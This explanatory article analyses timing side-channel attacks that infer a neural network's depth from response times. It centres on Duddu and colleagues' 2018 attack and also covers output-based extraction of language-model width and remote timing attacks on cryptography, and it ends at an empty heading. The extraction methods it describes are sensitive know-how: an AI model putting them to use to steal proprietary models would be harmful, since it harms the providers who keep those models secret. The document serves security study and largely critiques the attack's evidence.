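# Remote timing attacks that extract neural network architecture, compared with local cache attacks and physical-access attacks

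## What is architecture extraction, and what is a side channel?

Architecture extraction means recovering a neural network's architecture when its owner has kept it secret. The architecture is the number, types, order and sizes of the network's layers. Security researchers treat architecture extraction as a branch of model extraction, also called model stealing, which covers any attempt to obtain all or part of a secret model.

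A side channel leaks information through how a computer carries out a computation, rather than through its result. Examples include running time, processor cache use, a chip's power draw and the radiation it emits. A remote timing attack relies on running time alone. The attacker sends inputs to a service over a network, measures how long the answers take, and infers the model's structure from those delays.

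### Layers, architecture and weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, does a fixed kind of arithmetic on it and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a score for each possible label. Convolutional neural networks, which engineers use mainly for images, usually contain three types of layer, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022).

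A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers in the filter by the values underneath and adds up the products, so each filter produces a map of where some local pattern occurs. The kernel size is the side length of the grid, commonly 3 or 5. A pooling layer shrinks these maps, for example by keeping the largest value in each small block (max pooling). A fully connected layer computes each output from all of its inputs, with a separate multiplier for each input-output pair. It usually comes at the end and turns the maps into label scores. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of filters in a convolutional layer, or the number of outputs, also called neurons, in a fully connected layer.

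*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) describes a timing attack on a small neural network that sorts colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes.

| Layer | Type | Filters or outputs | Kernel size | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional | 32 | 3 | 896 |
| 2 | Convolutional | 32 | 3 | 9,248 |
| 3 | Max pooling | – | – | 0 |
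| 4 | Convolutional | 64 | 3 | 18,496 |
| 5 | Convolutional | 64 | 3 | 36,928 |
| 6 | Max pooling | – | – | 0 |
| 7 | Convolutional | 128 | 3 | 73,856 |
| 8 | Convolutional | 128 | 3 | 147,584 |
| 9 | Max pooling | – | – | 0 |
| Output | Fully connected | 10 | – | 20,490 |

Duddu and colleagues list only the nine convolutional and pooling layers, give the depth as nine, and report a total of 309,290 trained numbers. The other figures are calculated. Each filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 multipliers and one added constant, and 32 such filters make 896. The rows of the table add up to 307,498. The remaining 1,792 is exactly what batch normalisation, a rescaling step that stores four numbers per filter, would need.

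The first four columns of the table describe the architecture. The weights are the values of those 309,290 numbers. A designer fixes the architecture before training, which then adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on labelled examples. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore do different jobs. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, call architectural details such as the number of layers and neurons per layer macro-parameters, and the weights micro-parameters.

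### Secrecy, and the reasons to break it

Inference is running a trained network on a new input. Many companies sell inference while keeping the model on their own servers. Customers reach it through a prediction API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard arrangement on commercial machine-learning platforms, where customers can see neither the architecture nor the weights. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, some platforms withhold the finished model even from the customer who paid for its training.

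Companies that build large language models often disclose just as little. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture and the model's size, citing "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models" (quoted in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers still publish no such details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on 100 disclosure items, one of which is a detailed description of the architecture. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

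OpenAI's reasons roughly match what an attacker could gain. A competitor may want the design itself, because choosing an architecture takes expertise and many rounds of trial and error. Someone who obtains a good one can skip much of that work and train it on other data for another purpose. But the architecture alone is far from a working copy, since the thief still needs data and computing time to train a useful model.

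A second use is preparing further attacks, especially adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker who cannot inspect the target computes these changes on other networks and hopes they also work on the target. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of those networks matters, using classifiers from well-known families such as VGG and ResNet. ResNets erred on 30% of unaltered images, 57% of images with changes computed on VGG networks, and 87% of images with changes computed on other ResNets. Knowing the target's family therefore helps, though the gain is smaller over an attacker who spreads the effort across several families. The error rate was 82.2% with that approach, 85.7% when Oh and colleagues first predicted the family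 from the target's answers and concentrated on it, and 100% with full access to the target.

Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights. Methods for computing a network's weights from its outputs have nearly always assumed that the attacker already knows the architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why the best-known method fails without that knowledge. That method gathers evidence about individual neurons and sorts it into clusters. The largest clusters belong to the layer under attack, and the rest mostly to deeper layers. An attacker who knows that the layer has 64 neurons keeps the 64 largest clusters, but one who doesn't know the layer's size has no rule for how many to keep.

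Architecture extraction also has legitimate uses. Ellis and colleagues mention auditors and forensic investigators who come across an unknown model behind an API and need to characterise it.

### Extraction from outputs alone

The obvious way to study a hidden model is to look at its answers, but this can take a lot of computation, and researchers developed timing attacks partly to avoid that. Duddu and colleagues justified theirs by claiming that an output-only search for a simple seven-layer network takes 40 GPU days (one graphics processor running for 40 days), even if the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. They took the figure from Oh and colleagues, who reported it for something else.

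Oh and colleagues used the 40 GPU days to train 10,000 small classifiers of handwritten digits, at about five minutes each. The classifiers varied in twelve attributes, including kernel size and the number of convolutional layers. The researchers then trained another network, a metamodel, to predict those attributes from a classifier's answers to 100 query images. Its best version averaged 80.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It reached 97.7% for kernel size and 80.3% for the number of convolutional layers. Once trained, the metamodel can be used on any number of similar targets, with 100 queries each. The main obstacle was scale, because Oh and colleagues judged it computationally prohibitive to train thousands of the much larger classifiers needed for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method also became less accurate when the target gave less detailed answers.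 A simpler metamodel scored 73.4% when it received a probability for every digit, but 39.5% when it received only the top choice.

Later work replaced this brute force with linear algebra. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a large matrix to produce a score for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. The number *h* is the model's hidden dimension. The vocabulary is far larger, often tens of thousands of tokens, but every list of scores lies in a space of only *h* dimensions. Carlini and colleagues collected the scores for many random prompts and counted how many of the lists were linearly independent. This count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *h*, then stays there. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048.

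The method depends on what the API returns. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, and Ellis and colleagues report that the restrictions providers have since imposed make the method inapplicable. It also yields only the width, because the count doesn't depend on how many layers lie beneath the last one.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a different quantity, the total number of parameters, from text answers alone. Storing facts takes parameters, so a model that recalls more obscure facts must be larger. Li calibrated a set of 1,400 questions on 93 models of known size, and the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. The total does not show how the parameters are divided among layers.

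The newest and fullest recovery from outputs so far is by Shen and colleagues, who in September 2026 obtained the depth, widths and weights of fully connected ReLU networks together. ReLU units pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is therefore made up of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off, and each kink carries information about that neuron's weights. Starting from the first layer, the attacker guesses that it contains one neuron, then two, and so on, and tries at each step to recover the weights of the next layer. Once the guess is too high, each recovered list of weights ends in as many zeros as there are excess neurons in the guess.

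On a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs (about 55,000 parameters), the attack took about 14 million queries and two and a half hours. A variant that relies on a different signal took 8 million queries and 44 minutes. Shen and colleagues had access to the network's raw numerical outputs. They leave convolutional layers to future work, so the method does not cover even the ten-class network in the table above.

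### What a side channel adds

The amount of computation a network does depends far more on its architecture than on its weights. The first layer in the table applies 32 filters of 27 multipliers at 32 by 32 positions, which takes 884,736 multiplications whatever the multipliers' values. With a kernel size of 5 instead of 3, the same layer would need 2,457,600. Differences of that size can show up in the computation's running time, memory traffic and power consumption. An owner who trims the output to a single label removes much of the evidence that Oh and colleagues used but does not change the amount of computation.

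Cryptographers have long exploited such leaks. Méndez Real and Salvador recount how attackers have used side channels to recover secret keys from mathematically secure ciphers, because the weakness lay in the machine that ran the cipher. Work on extracting models from their outputs alone does not consider side channels. Carlini and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the attacker can infer nothing from timing.

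An attacker can also combine the two sources of evidence. Ellis and colleagues estimate a language model's width from its outputs, then use that width and the model's response times to estimate its depth. For models with billions of parameters, they needed more than 200 billion tokens in total, but only 10 million of those were for the timing measurements.

The side channels an attacker can use depend on where the attacker is. The survey *Side channel attacks for architecture extraction of neural networks* (2021) sorts attacks by access into remote, local and physical. A remote attacker has only a network connection to the service and, in a timing attack, measures only how long it takes to respond. A local attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim's model (co-location) and observes a shared resource, such as the processor's cache. A physical attacker has the device or is close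 to it, and directly measures properties such as its power use, electromagnetic emissions or memory bus traffic. Méndez Real and Salvador instead use "remote" for attacks in which software reads a device's built-in power sensors. The distinction matters most for cloud services, where, as *DeepTheft* (2023) points out, an outsider has almost no chance of getting near the hardware.

An attacker in any of these positions can infer little from the raw signal alone. For example, a delay of 36 milliseconds can't be matched to a network's depth until the attacker knows how long networks of various depths take on the same hardware. Many attacks therefore begin with profiling, in which the attacker runs known models on a copy of the victim's machine and records the side-channel signal each one produces.

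Profiling raises a distinction between extraction and identification, which published claims often blur. Extraction means recovering the structure of a model that may be unlike any the attacker has seen. Identification, or fingerprinting, means deciding which model from a known list a service is running. Oh and colleagues were doing identification when they predicted the family of an ImageNet classifier. They used 19 public networks in five families, and with 100 queries they predicted the right family 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the prediction is always one of those five families, even if the service runs something else. Their digit experiment is closer to extraction, because the metamodel predicts each attribute separately and can produce a combination that was not in its training set, though it still chooses each value from a fixed list. In one test they trained it only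 on classifiers with two or three layers of each kind, then tested it on classifiers with four. Because it could not answer "four", they left the layer counts out of the scoring. On the other attributes, the best version kept about 81% of its advantage over chance.

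## How can total running time reveal a network's depth?

A computer usually runs a neural network one layer at a time, because each layer works on the output of the one before it. Every layer adds to the total running time, so a deeper network generally takes longer than a shallower one of the same kind. In 2018 Duddu and colleagues proposed that an attacker could measure how long a hidden network takes to answer, estimate its depth from that time, and use the depth to narrow a search for a good copy. Their paper is the starting point for timing attacks on the architecture of remote models, although they tested the idea on a single machine and not over a computer network.

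How well total running time can reveal a network's depth depends on how much of that time comes from depth rather than from the rest of the design.

### The cost of a layer

Most of the work in an image classifier is multiplication, and the number of multiplications in a layer follows from its dimensions. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of maps, which engineers call channels, and produces another stack with one channel per filter. It needs

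o_w × o_h × c_o × f_w × f_h × c_i

multiplications. Here f_w and f_h are the width and height of a filter and c_i is the number of input channels, so f_w × f_h × c_i is the number of multipliers in one filter. The layer has c_o filters and applies each of them at o_w × o_h positions, where o_w and o_h are the width and height of the output map. A fully connected layer with m inputs and n outputs needs m × n multiplications. Max pooling needs none, because it only compares values.

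The formula gives the counts below for the nine-layer classifier that Duddu and colleagues attacked. The pooling layers (3, 6 and 9) halve the height and width of the feature maps and perform no multiplications.

| Layer | Output map | Channels in and out | Trained numbers | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 3 to 32 | 896 | 884,736 |
| 2 | 32 × 32 | 32 to 32 | 9,248 | 9,437,184 |
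| 4 | 16 × 16 | 32 to 64 | 18,496 | 4,718,592 |
| 5 | 16 × 16 | 64 to 64 | 36,928 | 9,437,184 |
| 7 | 8 × 8 | 64 to 128 | 73,856 | 4,718,592 |
| 8 | 8 × 8 | 128 to 128 | 147,584 | 9,437,184 |
| Output | – | 2,048 to 10 | 20,490 | 20,480 |

The total is 38,653,952 multiplications. Layers 2, 5 and 8 each do the same number, although layer 8 has sixteen times as many weights as layer 2. Halving a feature map's height and width leaves a quarter of the positions, and doubling both the input and output channels quadruples the work at each position, so the changes cancel. The output layer has more weights than layer 4 but does only 0.05% of the total arithmetic. An attacker who measures running time therefore learns about the amount of computation, which can be very different from the number of weights.

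### Adding up the layers

When a machine finishes one layer before it starts the next, the network's running time is the sum of its layers' running times. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested this in *DLBricks* (2019) on 50 trained networks running on ordinary processors (CPUs). They cut each network into short sequences of layers, timed every distinct sequence separately and added up the results. On one type of Amazon server, the sums were within about 5% of the whole network's running time. Duddu and colleagues also found that total running time rose linearly with depth, both for plain stacks of layers and for ResNets, which have extra connections that skip over layers.

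Adding up the layers' times worked, according to Li and colleagues, because software at the time ran layers one after another on a CPU, even when two layers did not need each other's output. Some networks have many such independent layers. *Non-deep Networks* (2021), for example, describes ParNet, an image classifier that keeps its depth at around ten by arranging its layers in parallel branches that connect only at the beginning and the end. A machine that runs the branches at the same time takes only as long as the slowest branch, but one that runs them in turn takes the sum of their times, so the network would look much deeper to someone timing it.

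A network's depth also depends on which layers are counted. Li and colleagues list VGG-16 with 40 layers and ResNet-50 with 177 because they count steps such as activation functions separately, whereas the numbers in the names cover only layers with weights. Duddu and colleagues count pooling layers. An attacker's estimate follows the convention used to count layers in the profiled networks.

Even on a single machine, the number of multiplications in a network only roughly predicts its running time. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (He and Sun, 2014) compares the running times of two classifiers on the same graphics processor (GPU) with the same software. VGG-16, a plain stack of layers, needs almost ten times as many multiplications in its convolutional layers as GoogLeNet, which has many parallel branches, but it took only three times as long to run. The paper also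 estimates that fully connected and pooling layers, which its count leaves out, often take 5–10% of the computing time.

On small processors, a layer that needs fewer multiplications can even take longer to run. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, timed individual layers of a person-detecting network on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside sensors and appliances. On an Arduino board, one layer needed 295,000 multiplications and took 66 milliseconds, while another needed 590,000 and took 40 milliseconds. The first layer had too few input channels for the software to use the chip's instructions that do several multiplications at once, so most of its arithmetic ran more slowly. An attacker therefore does better to profile real networks than to rely on the formula.

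### What parallel hardware does to width

On parallel hardware, adding a layer tends to take more time than adding the same number of multiplications to an existing layer, a difference the formula ignores. The multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other, so a GPU can spread them over thousands of cores, but it cannot start the next layer until it has the results of this one. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) notes that, given enough parallel hardware, a shallow network finishes in two or three steps, while a deep one needs a number of steps proportional to its depth. On such a machine, total time would depend only on depth.

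Duddu and colleagues based their attack on this ideal. They argue that changing the number of filters in a layer should leave the total time unchanged, and they attribute the variation they saw to inefficient parallelism.

Real GPUs fall well short of the ideal. In the benchmarks of *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), a network with 40 wide layers ran 8 times as fast as a thin one with 1,001 layers and about the same accuracy. A network with 28 much wider layers was only 1.6 times as fast as the thin one. If depth alone set the time, the 40-layer network would have been about 25 times as fast and the 28-layer network about 36 times. (These are times for a training step, but the time to answer a query is a roughly constant fraction of that.)

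Part of the explanation is that a GPU's speed is often limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (Dollár, Singh and Girshick, 2021) timed an image classifier enlarged in four different ways. It compared each running time with the network's number of multiplications and its number of activations, the values that its convolutional layers output. Across the four ways of enlarging the network, running time had a correlation of 0.81 with multiplications and 0.99 with activations. Only some very large networks ran slower than their activations predicted, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

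This gives depth a larger share of the running time than the formula does, which helps the attacker. Doubling a layer's input and output channels quadruples its multiplications and doubles its activations. Stacking four copies of the layer also quadruples the multiplications, but it quadruples the activations too. Although widening a layer still adds some time, the same added arithmetic therefore takes about twice as much time when it comes from depth.

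Running time also rises unevenly as a layer gets wider. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed single convolutional layers with every filter count from 1 to 650 on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. The time jumped at 101, 192, 257, 385 and 513 filters and rose only slightly in between, so layers with 260 and 380 filters take nearly the same time. Layers whose filter count was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than layers with neighbouring counts.

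In another experiment, Barba Roque and Cruz kept the number of multiplications constant by shrinking the map as the kernel grew. Running time generally rose with kernel size, but the time for a layer with 150 channels suddenly dropped from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the kernel size passed 19. Above that size, the layer ran faster than one with 100 channels, which does less than half as much arithmetic. The researchers think the likely causes are the GPU's cache filling up and Nvidia's software switching between convolution algorithms. Neither is related to depth, and an attacker could anticipate the jumps only by profiling on the same chip with the same software.

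### One total, many networks

A single total running time cannot determine a network's depth, because wider layers also take longer. For a 16 × 16 map and 3 × 3 kernels, a layer with 128 input and 128 output channels needs 16 × 16 × 128 × 3 × 3 × 128 = 37,748,736 multiplications. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels needs 9,437,184, so four of them need the same number as the one wider layer. On a machine that multiplies at a steady rate, the one layer and the four layers take the same time.

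He and Sun built whole networks on this principle to find the most accurate design for a given amount of computation. They repeatedly replaced some layers with others that need the same total computation. For example, they replaced the last three of their baseline's five convolutional layers with six narrower ones, and then with nine narrower still. The resulting networks have eight and eleven convolutional layers and need exactly as many multiplications as the baseline. Their fourteen networks, including the baseline, have between five and eleven convolutional layers, and each needs between 93% and 102% as much computation as the baseline. They report that for most of their models the actual running time scaled well with the calculated amount of computation.

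On a GPU whose speed depends on the number of activations, the four narrow layers in the example with 64 and 128 channels should take about twice as long as the wide layer, because they write out 65,536 values and the wide layer writes out 16 × 16 × 128 = 32,768. But two layers with 64 filters should then take about as long as one layer with 128, since they write out the same number of values. As long as a wider layer takes any longer than a narrower one, some shallow, wide network will have the same total running time as a deep, narrow one.

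The timings that Duddu and colleagues published contain such overlaps. They cover six of the networks used for profiling, three variants of VGG-16 and three of VGG-19.

| Network | Parameters | Time for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 variants | 133,048,360 | 0.495 s |
| | 138,357,544 | 0.597 s |
| | 156,053,800 | 0.863 s |
| VGG-19 variants | 136,588,328 | 0.551 s |
| | 143,667,240 | 0.764 s |
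| | 168,441,896 | 1.112 s |

The slowest VGG-16 took 74% longer than the fastest, although both have the same depth, and the fastest VGG-19 ran faster than two of the three VGG-16s. Nobody could tell from these six entries whether a network that took 0.55 seconds had 16 or 19 layers.

The attacker's estimate is therefore the average depth of the profiled networks with this running time. It is accurate when the target resembles those networks, with widths that grow in the usual way from layer to layer, and poor when the target's designer balanced width and depth in an unusual way.

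### The 2018 attack step by step

Duddu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the target network and see its answers but has no access to its hardware. The attacker knows what kind of data the network handles but not its training data. The attack has three phases.

The setup phase begins with profiling. Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks that differed in depth and layer settings. The attacker also assembles a set of training images through membership inference, which involves sending candidate images to the target and using its confidence in each answer to judge whether the image was in its training data. The attacker labels these images with the target's answers.

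In the attack phase, the attacker sends queries to the target, averages the response times and feeds the average to a regressor, a program trained on the 100 timed networks to predict depth from time. Duddu and colleagues compared five kinds of regressor. A random forest, which fits many decision trees to different parts of the data and averages their predictions, performed best. Boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier trees, came second.

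The paper stresses that this phase takes a constant number of queries, however large the target is, because every query reveals the same fact. That is true of the timing, but labelling training images with the target's answers takes one query per image, and the dataset used, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images.

In the reconstruction phase, the attacker fixes the depth at the estimated value and searches for a substitute network that behaves like the target. Duddu and colleagues automated this search with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. A small network, the controller, proposes a kernel size and a number of filters for each layer in turn. The computer then trains the proposed network for 20 passes over the data, using the target's answers instead of the true labels. This method, called distillation, trains the network to copy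 the target, including its mistakes. The candidate's accuracy on held-out images determines the controller's reward, and the controller shifts towards choices that scored well.

The controller could pick a kernel size of 3 or 5 and 32, 64 or 128 filters. After 50 candidates, the search returned the most accurate one. (Duddu and colleagues also describe cubing the accuracy and clipping the reward to between −0.05 and 0.05. Taken literally, that would give every candidate above 37% accuracy the same reward, so they presumably clipped the change in reward from one candidate to the next.)

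They tested the method on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, including the nine-layer one above, and ran everything on one Intel server processor.

| True depth | Measured time | Random forest's estimate | Boosted trees' estimate | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 s | 8.8 | 8.1 | 88.03% | 86.06% |
| 11 | 0.107 s | 10.15 | 10.02 | 89.26% | 85.65% |
| 13 | 0.186 s | 12.8 | 12.6 | 90.19% | 85.3% |

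Duddu and colleagues conclude that the regressors found the correct depth for all three targets and that every substitute came within 5% of its target's accuracy.

### How accurate was the depth estimate?

The regressors do not return whole numbers, so Duddu and colleagues rounded each estimate up. That turned 10.15 into the correct answer of 11, where rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10. With the boosted trees, ordinary rounding would have given 8, 10 and 13, which is wrong for two of the three targets. Rounding up works only when the regressor underestimates by less than one layer, which the method does not guarantee.

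In their wider test, the random forest predicted depth on the timing set with a mean squared error of 3.77, or a typical error of about 1.9 layers. Its R² was 0.865, meaning that its predictions accounted for 86.5% of the variation in depth. These figures imply that the depths had a standard deviation of about 5.3 layers, which is the typical error from always guessing the average depth. Running time therefore helps predict depth, but an error of about two layers is too large to tell a 9-layer network from an 11-layer one reliably.

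If the forest's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, rounding up would give the right depth only about one time in five, so three correct answers out of three would be lucky. The odds are better if most errors are small and a few are very large, but Duddu and colleagues do not publish enough detail to show whether this is the case.

The choice of regressor made less difference than the paper suggests. Ridge regression, which fits a straight line, was barely worse than the forest, with an R² of 0.840 and a typical error of 2.1 layers, although the paper says that linear models fail to capture the variation in the timings.

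The regressors' inputs are also unclear. The formal description of the attack uses only pairs of time and depth, but a caption lists the number of parameters as an input, and an attacker would not know that number for a secret model.

The profiled networks also look much larger than the targets. The six published entries have between 133 and 168 million parameters, while the three targets have between 0.3 and 1.3 million. The other 94 networks may have included small ones suited to the targets, but the paper prints no examples. Duddu and colleagues also warn that timings do not carry over between kinds of input. The same VGG network took 0.442 seconds on 28 × 28 greyscale digits and 0.638 seconds on the slightly larger colour pictures of CIFAR-10, so the attacker has to train a separate regressor for each kind of input.

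The measured times also grow much faster than the amount of arithmetic. By the formula, the three targets need 38.7, 43.4 and 62.2 million multiplications. From the smallest to the largest, the arithmetic grows by 61% and the depth by 44%, but the measured time grows more than fivefold. A straight line through the first and last times, plotted against depth, implies that a network of about eight layers would take no time. Something other than the layers' arithmetic must have contributed heavily to these measurements. Duddu and colleagues offer no explanation, and three points are too few to find one.

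### How close were the substitutes to the targets?

A substitute can have nearly the same accuracy as the target but quite different layers, as a comparison for the nine-layer target shows.

| Layer | Target | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 filters, kernel 3 | 64 filters, kernel 3 |
| 2 | 32 filters, kernel 3 | 32 filters, kernel 5 |
| 3 | Max pooling | 128 filters, kernel 3 |
| 4 | 64 filters, kernel 3 | 64 filters, kernel 5 |
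| 5 | 64 filters, kernel 3 | 128 filters, kernel 3 |
| 6 | Max pooling | 64 filters, kernel 5 |
| 7 | 128 filters, kernel 3 | 32 filters, kernel 5 |
| 8 | 128 filters, kernel 3 | 128 filters, kernel 3 |
| 9 | Max pooling | Average of each map |

The substitute matches the target only at layer 8. It has eight convolutional layers and 535,114 trained parameters, while the target has six and 309,290. The other two substitutes also match their targets at only one position each. With six options per layer, picking at random would produce about one match per network, so the search did no better than chance at recovering the layers.

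The controller could not have found the true designs, because Duddu and colleagues had replaced max pooling with convolutional layers throughout and all three targets contain max pooling. The two deeper targets also have layers with 256 filters, which the controller could not choose.

Even if the search space had included the right design, knowing the depth would have left most of the architecture unknown. The search tried 50 designs, but two kernel sizes and three filter counts make six options per layer, which allows about 1.7 million (6⁸) combinations for eight layers, 60 million for ten, and 2.2 billion for twelve.

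Knowing the depth shrinks the search more for shallow networks than for deep ones. There are about 2.6 billion possible stacks of one to twelve such layers. Learning that the target has eight layers cuts that to 1.7 million, but learning that it has twelve removes only a sixth of the possibilities, because most of the stacks have twelve layers.

The substitutes' accuracy is also weak evidence for the depth estimate, because networks of very different depths can reach the same accuracy when they learn from another network's answers. Ba and Caruana, whose work Duddu and colleagues cite for their training method, showed this on CIFAR-10 by training networks with a single convolutional layer to imitate deeper ones. One reached 84.9% accuracy by copying a network with three convolutional layers that scored 88.0%, and another reached 85.8% by copying a group of four networks. The substitutes of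 Duddu and colleagues, which had between 8 and 12 convolutional layers, scored 85.3–86.1%.

The comparison is imperfect because the shallow students had about 70 million parameters and learned from more than a million images. Even so, their results mean that an attacker who guessed the wrong depth might well have ended up with an equally good substitute. Duddu and colleagues did not test this by repeating the search with the wrong depth. The gap between target and substitute also widened with depth, from 2.0 percentage points for the nine-layer target to 4.9 for the thirteen-layer one.

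The substitutes are still useful to a thief who only wants a classifier that performs about as well as the target. But much of that performance comes from the target's answers on the training images, and the target's architecture remains secret.

### A time that no customer can measure

Duddu and colleagues describe their attacker as remote, but they took their timings on the machine that ran the networks, with Python's process_time() function. *PEP 418* (Simpson, Jewett and colleagues, 2012), the design document that added the function to Python, defines its result as the total processor time that one program has used. Duddu and colleagues chose it because it leaves out the time the program spends asleep and the time the processor spends on other programs. A customer of a prediction API cannot read this clock and sees only the time between sending an input and receiving the answer.

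Processor time can differ greatly from the time the customer waits. It adds up the work of all cores, and Duddu and colleagues report 40 cores. If all 40 work for one millisecond at the same time, the customer waits one millisecond but process_time() records 40 milliseconds. Conversely, when a program waits for other programs to use the processor, the customer's wait grows without adding to process_time(). Simpson and colleagues warn that processor seconds "do not map directly to user response time".

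Measuring processor time also undermines the argument behind the attack. The attack relies on parallel hardware to hide a layer's width by doing its multiplications at the same time, which shortens the elapsed time. But processor time adds up the time spent on every core, so it still reflects all of the work in a wide layer.

In a real attack, the attacker would need to match the victim's software as well as its processor. Duddu and colleagues write that timings from one kind of hardware can be used against any model that runs on the same hardware. But when Zhang and colleagues ran one small speech-recognition network on one microcontroller board, plain code took 488.3 milliseconds to produce an answer, while code that used an optimised library took 46.2. An attacker who profiled with the wrong software would have been off by a factor of about ten, far more than the difference between any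 two of the VGG variants.

Duddu and colleagues give a formula for the remote case but no experiment. In the formula, response time is the processing time multiplied by a constant, plus the messages' travel time, plus jitter, the random variation in that travel time. An attacker would have to estimate the travel time and jitter and subtract them, which is a separate problem.

Later researchers rely less on a single total running time. Some try only to identify the network, while Ellis and colleagues, working on language models, estimate the width separately before inferring the depth. They need the width first because, in their equation, the time to process a long prompt is proportional to the number of layers multiplied by the hidden dimension, or width. A model with 40 layers and a width of 4,096 would therefore take the same time as one with 80 layers and a width of 2,048.

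## Can running time be measured accurately across a network?

The wait that a customer of a prediction API can time includes more than the model's running time. Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, split such a wait into its parts in order to study attacks on web servers:

t_res = a × t_proc + t_net + jitter

Here t_res is the response time the attacker measures, t_proc is the time the server spends processing the request, and t_net is the messages' average round-trip travel time. Jitter is the difference between one response and that average, so it can be positive or negative. It includes irregularities inside the server as well as on the network. Duddu and colleagues give a formula of the same form for a remote attack.

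Crosby and colleagues use the constant a to correct for small differences in how fast computers' clocks run. In their experiments, a was within about 1% of 1. A 1% error would shift a 36-millisecond measurement by 0.36 milliseconds, which hardly matters. The formula can leave out the processor's speed because they assumed that the attacker already knew the target's hardware and software.

They also assumed that the attacker compares two requests to the same server. Both requests have the same t_net, so it disappears when the attacker subtracts one response time from the other. An attacker estimating a neural network's depth instead compares the victim's response time with times profiled on their own machine. They therefore have to estimate t_net separately, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in the running time. Timing a request that the server rejects without running the model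 would give a rough estimate of t_net.

### Lessons from attacks on cryptography

Researchers first worked out how to handle jitter while attacking encryption. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Paul Kocher recovered secrets from the time that devices took to respond. Crosby and colleagues credit him with first showing that side channels are a general threat to common cryptographic algorithms.

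Early timing attacks mostly targeted weak devices such as smartcards. Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, extended them to ordinary servers. They extracted the private keys of a web server on their local network that used OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The attack took about 1.4 million queries and did not work across the internet. Crosby and colleagues later found that it depended on time differences of about 16 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second).

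Crosby and colleagues tested how small a timing difference an attacker could detect by sending millions of requests to a server that paused for a set time, between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds, before replying. The requests came from eight machines on their local network and from others in PlanetLab, a research network of computers around the world.

The jitter was lopsided, with a long tail of late responses, so the mean and the median were both poor summaries. On the internet, 75% or more of the measurements could be too noisy for fine timing. A low percentile of the response times, often below the sixth, worked much better. The fastest response was several times noisier than the best low percentile, even though networks can only add delay.

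With 1,000 measurements, the best-placed machines could reliably detect differences of 200 nanoseconds on the local network and 30 µs across the internet. Distance mattered little, and in one set of measurements the machine with the least jitter was on another continent. These results are a best case, because Crosby and colleagues tried 12,000 pairs of percentiles for each machine and kept the pair that worked best. A real attacker could not tell which pair worked best on the target and would have to choose one by practising on a known server.

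Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues avoided network jitter altogether in *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020) by using HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol that lets a client send several requests over one connection at once. The attacker puts two requests in a single packet, so any delay on the way to the server affects both equally. The server processes them side by side and numbers its replies in the order it sends them. The attacker checks only which reply the server sent first, so delays on the way back don't matter either.

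The server decrypts the first request before the second, so it starts processing the first slightly earlier. To compensate, Van Goethem and colleagues added 40 unneeded parameters to the first request's web address, which kept the server busy for about as long as the second decryption took. From a university in Belgium, they could detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds on Amazon servers with about 40,000 pairs of requests. Ordinary timing over the same connections could not reliably detect differences below 10 µs. It needed 23,220 requests to detect a 10 µs difference, even to servers within Europe, while their method needed 11 pairs.

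The technique is little use for finding a network's depth. Both requests must run on the victim's server, where the attacker cannot install a network of known depth for comparison. Two inputs to the same hidden model pass through the same layers, so the order of the answers does not reveal the number of layers. At best, an attacker could learn which of two models on the same server is slower, but not by how much.

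### How many measurements does it take?

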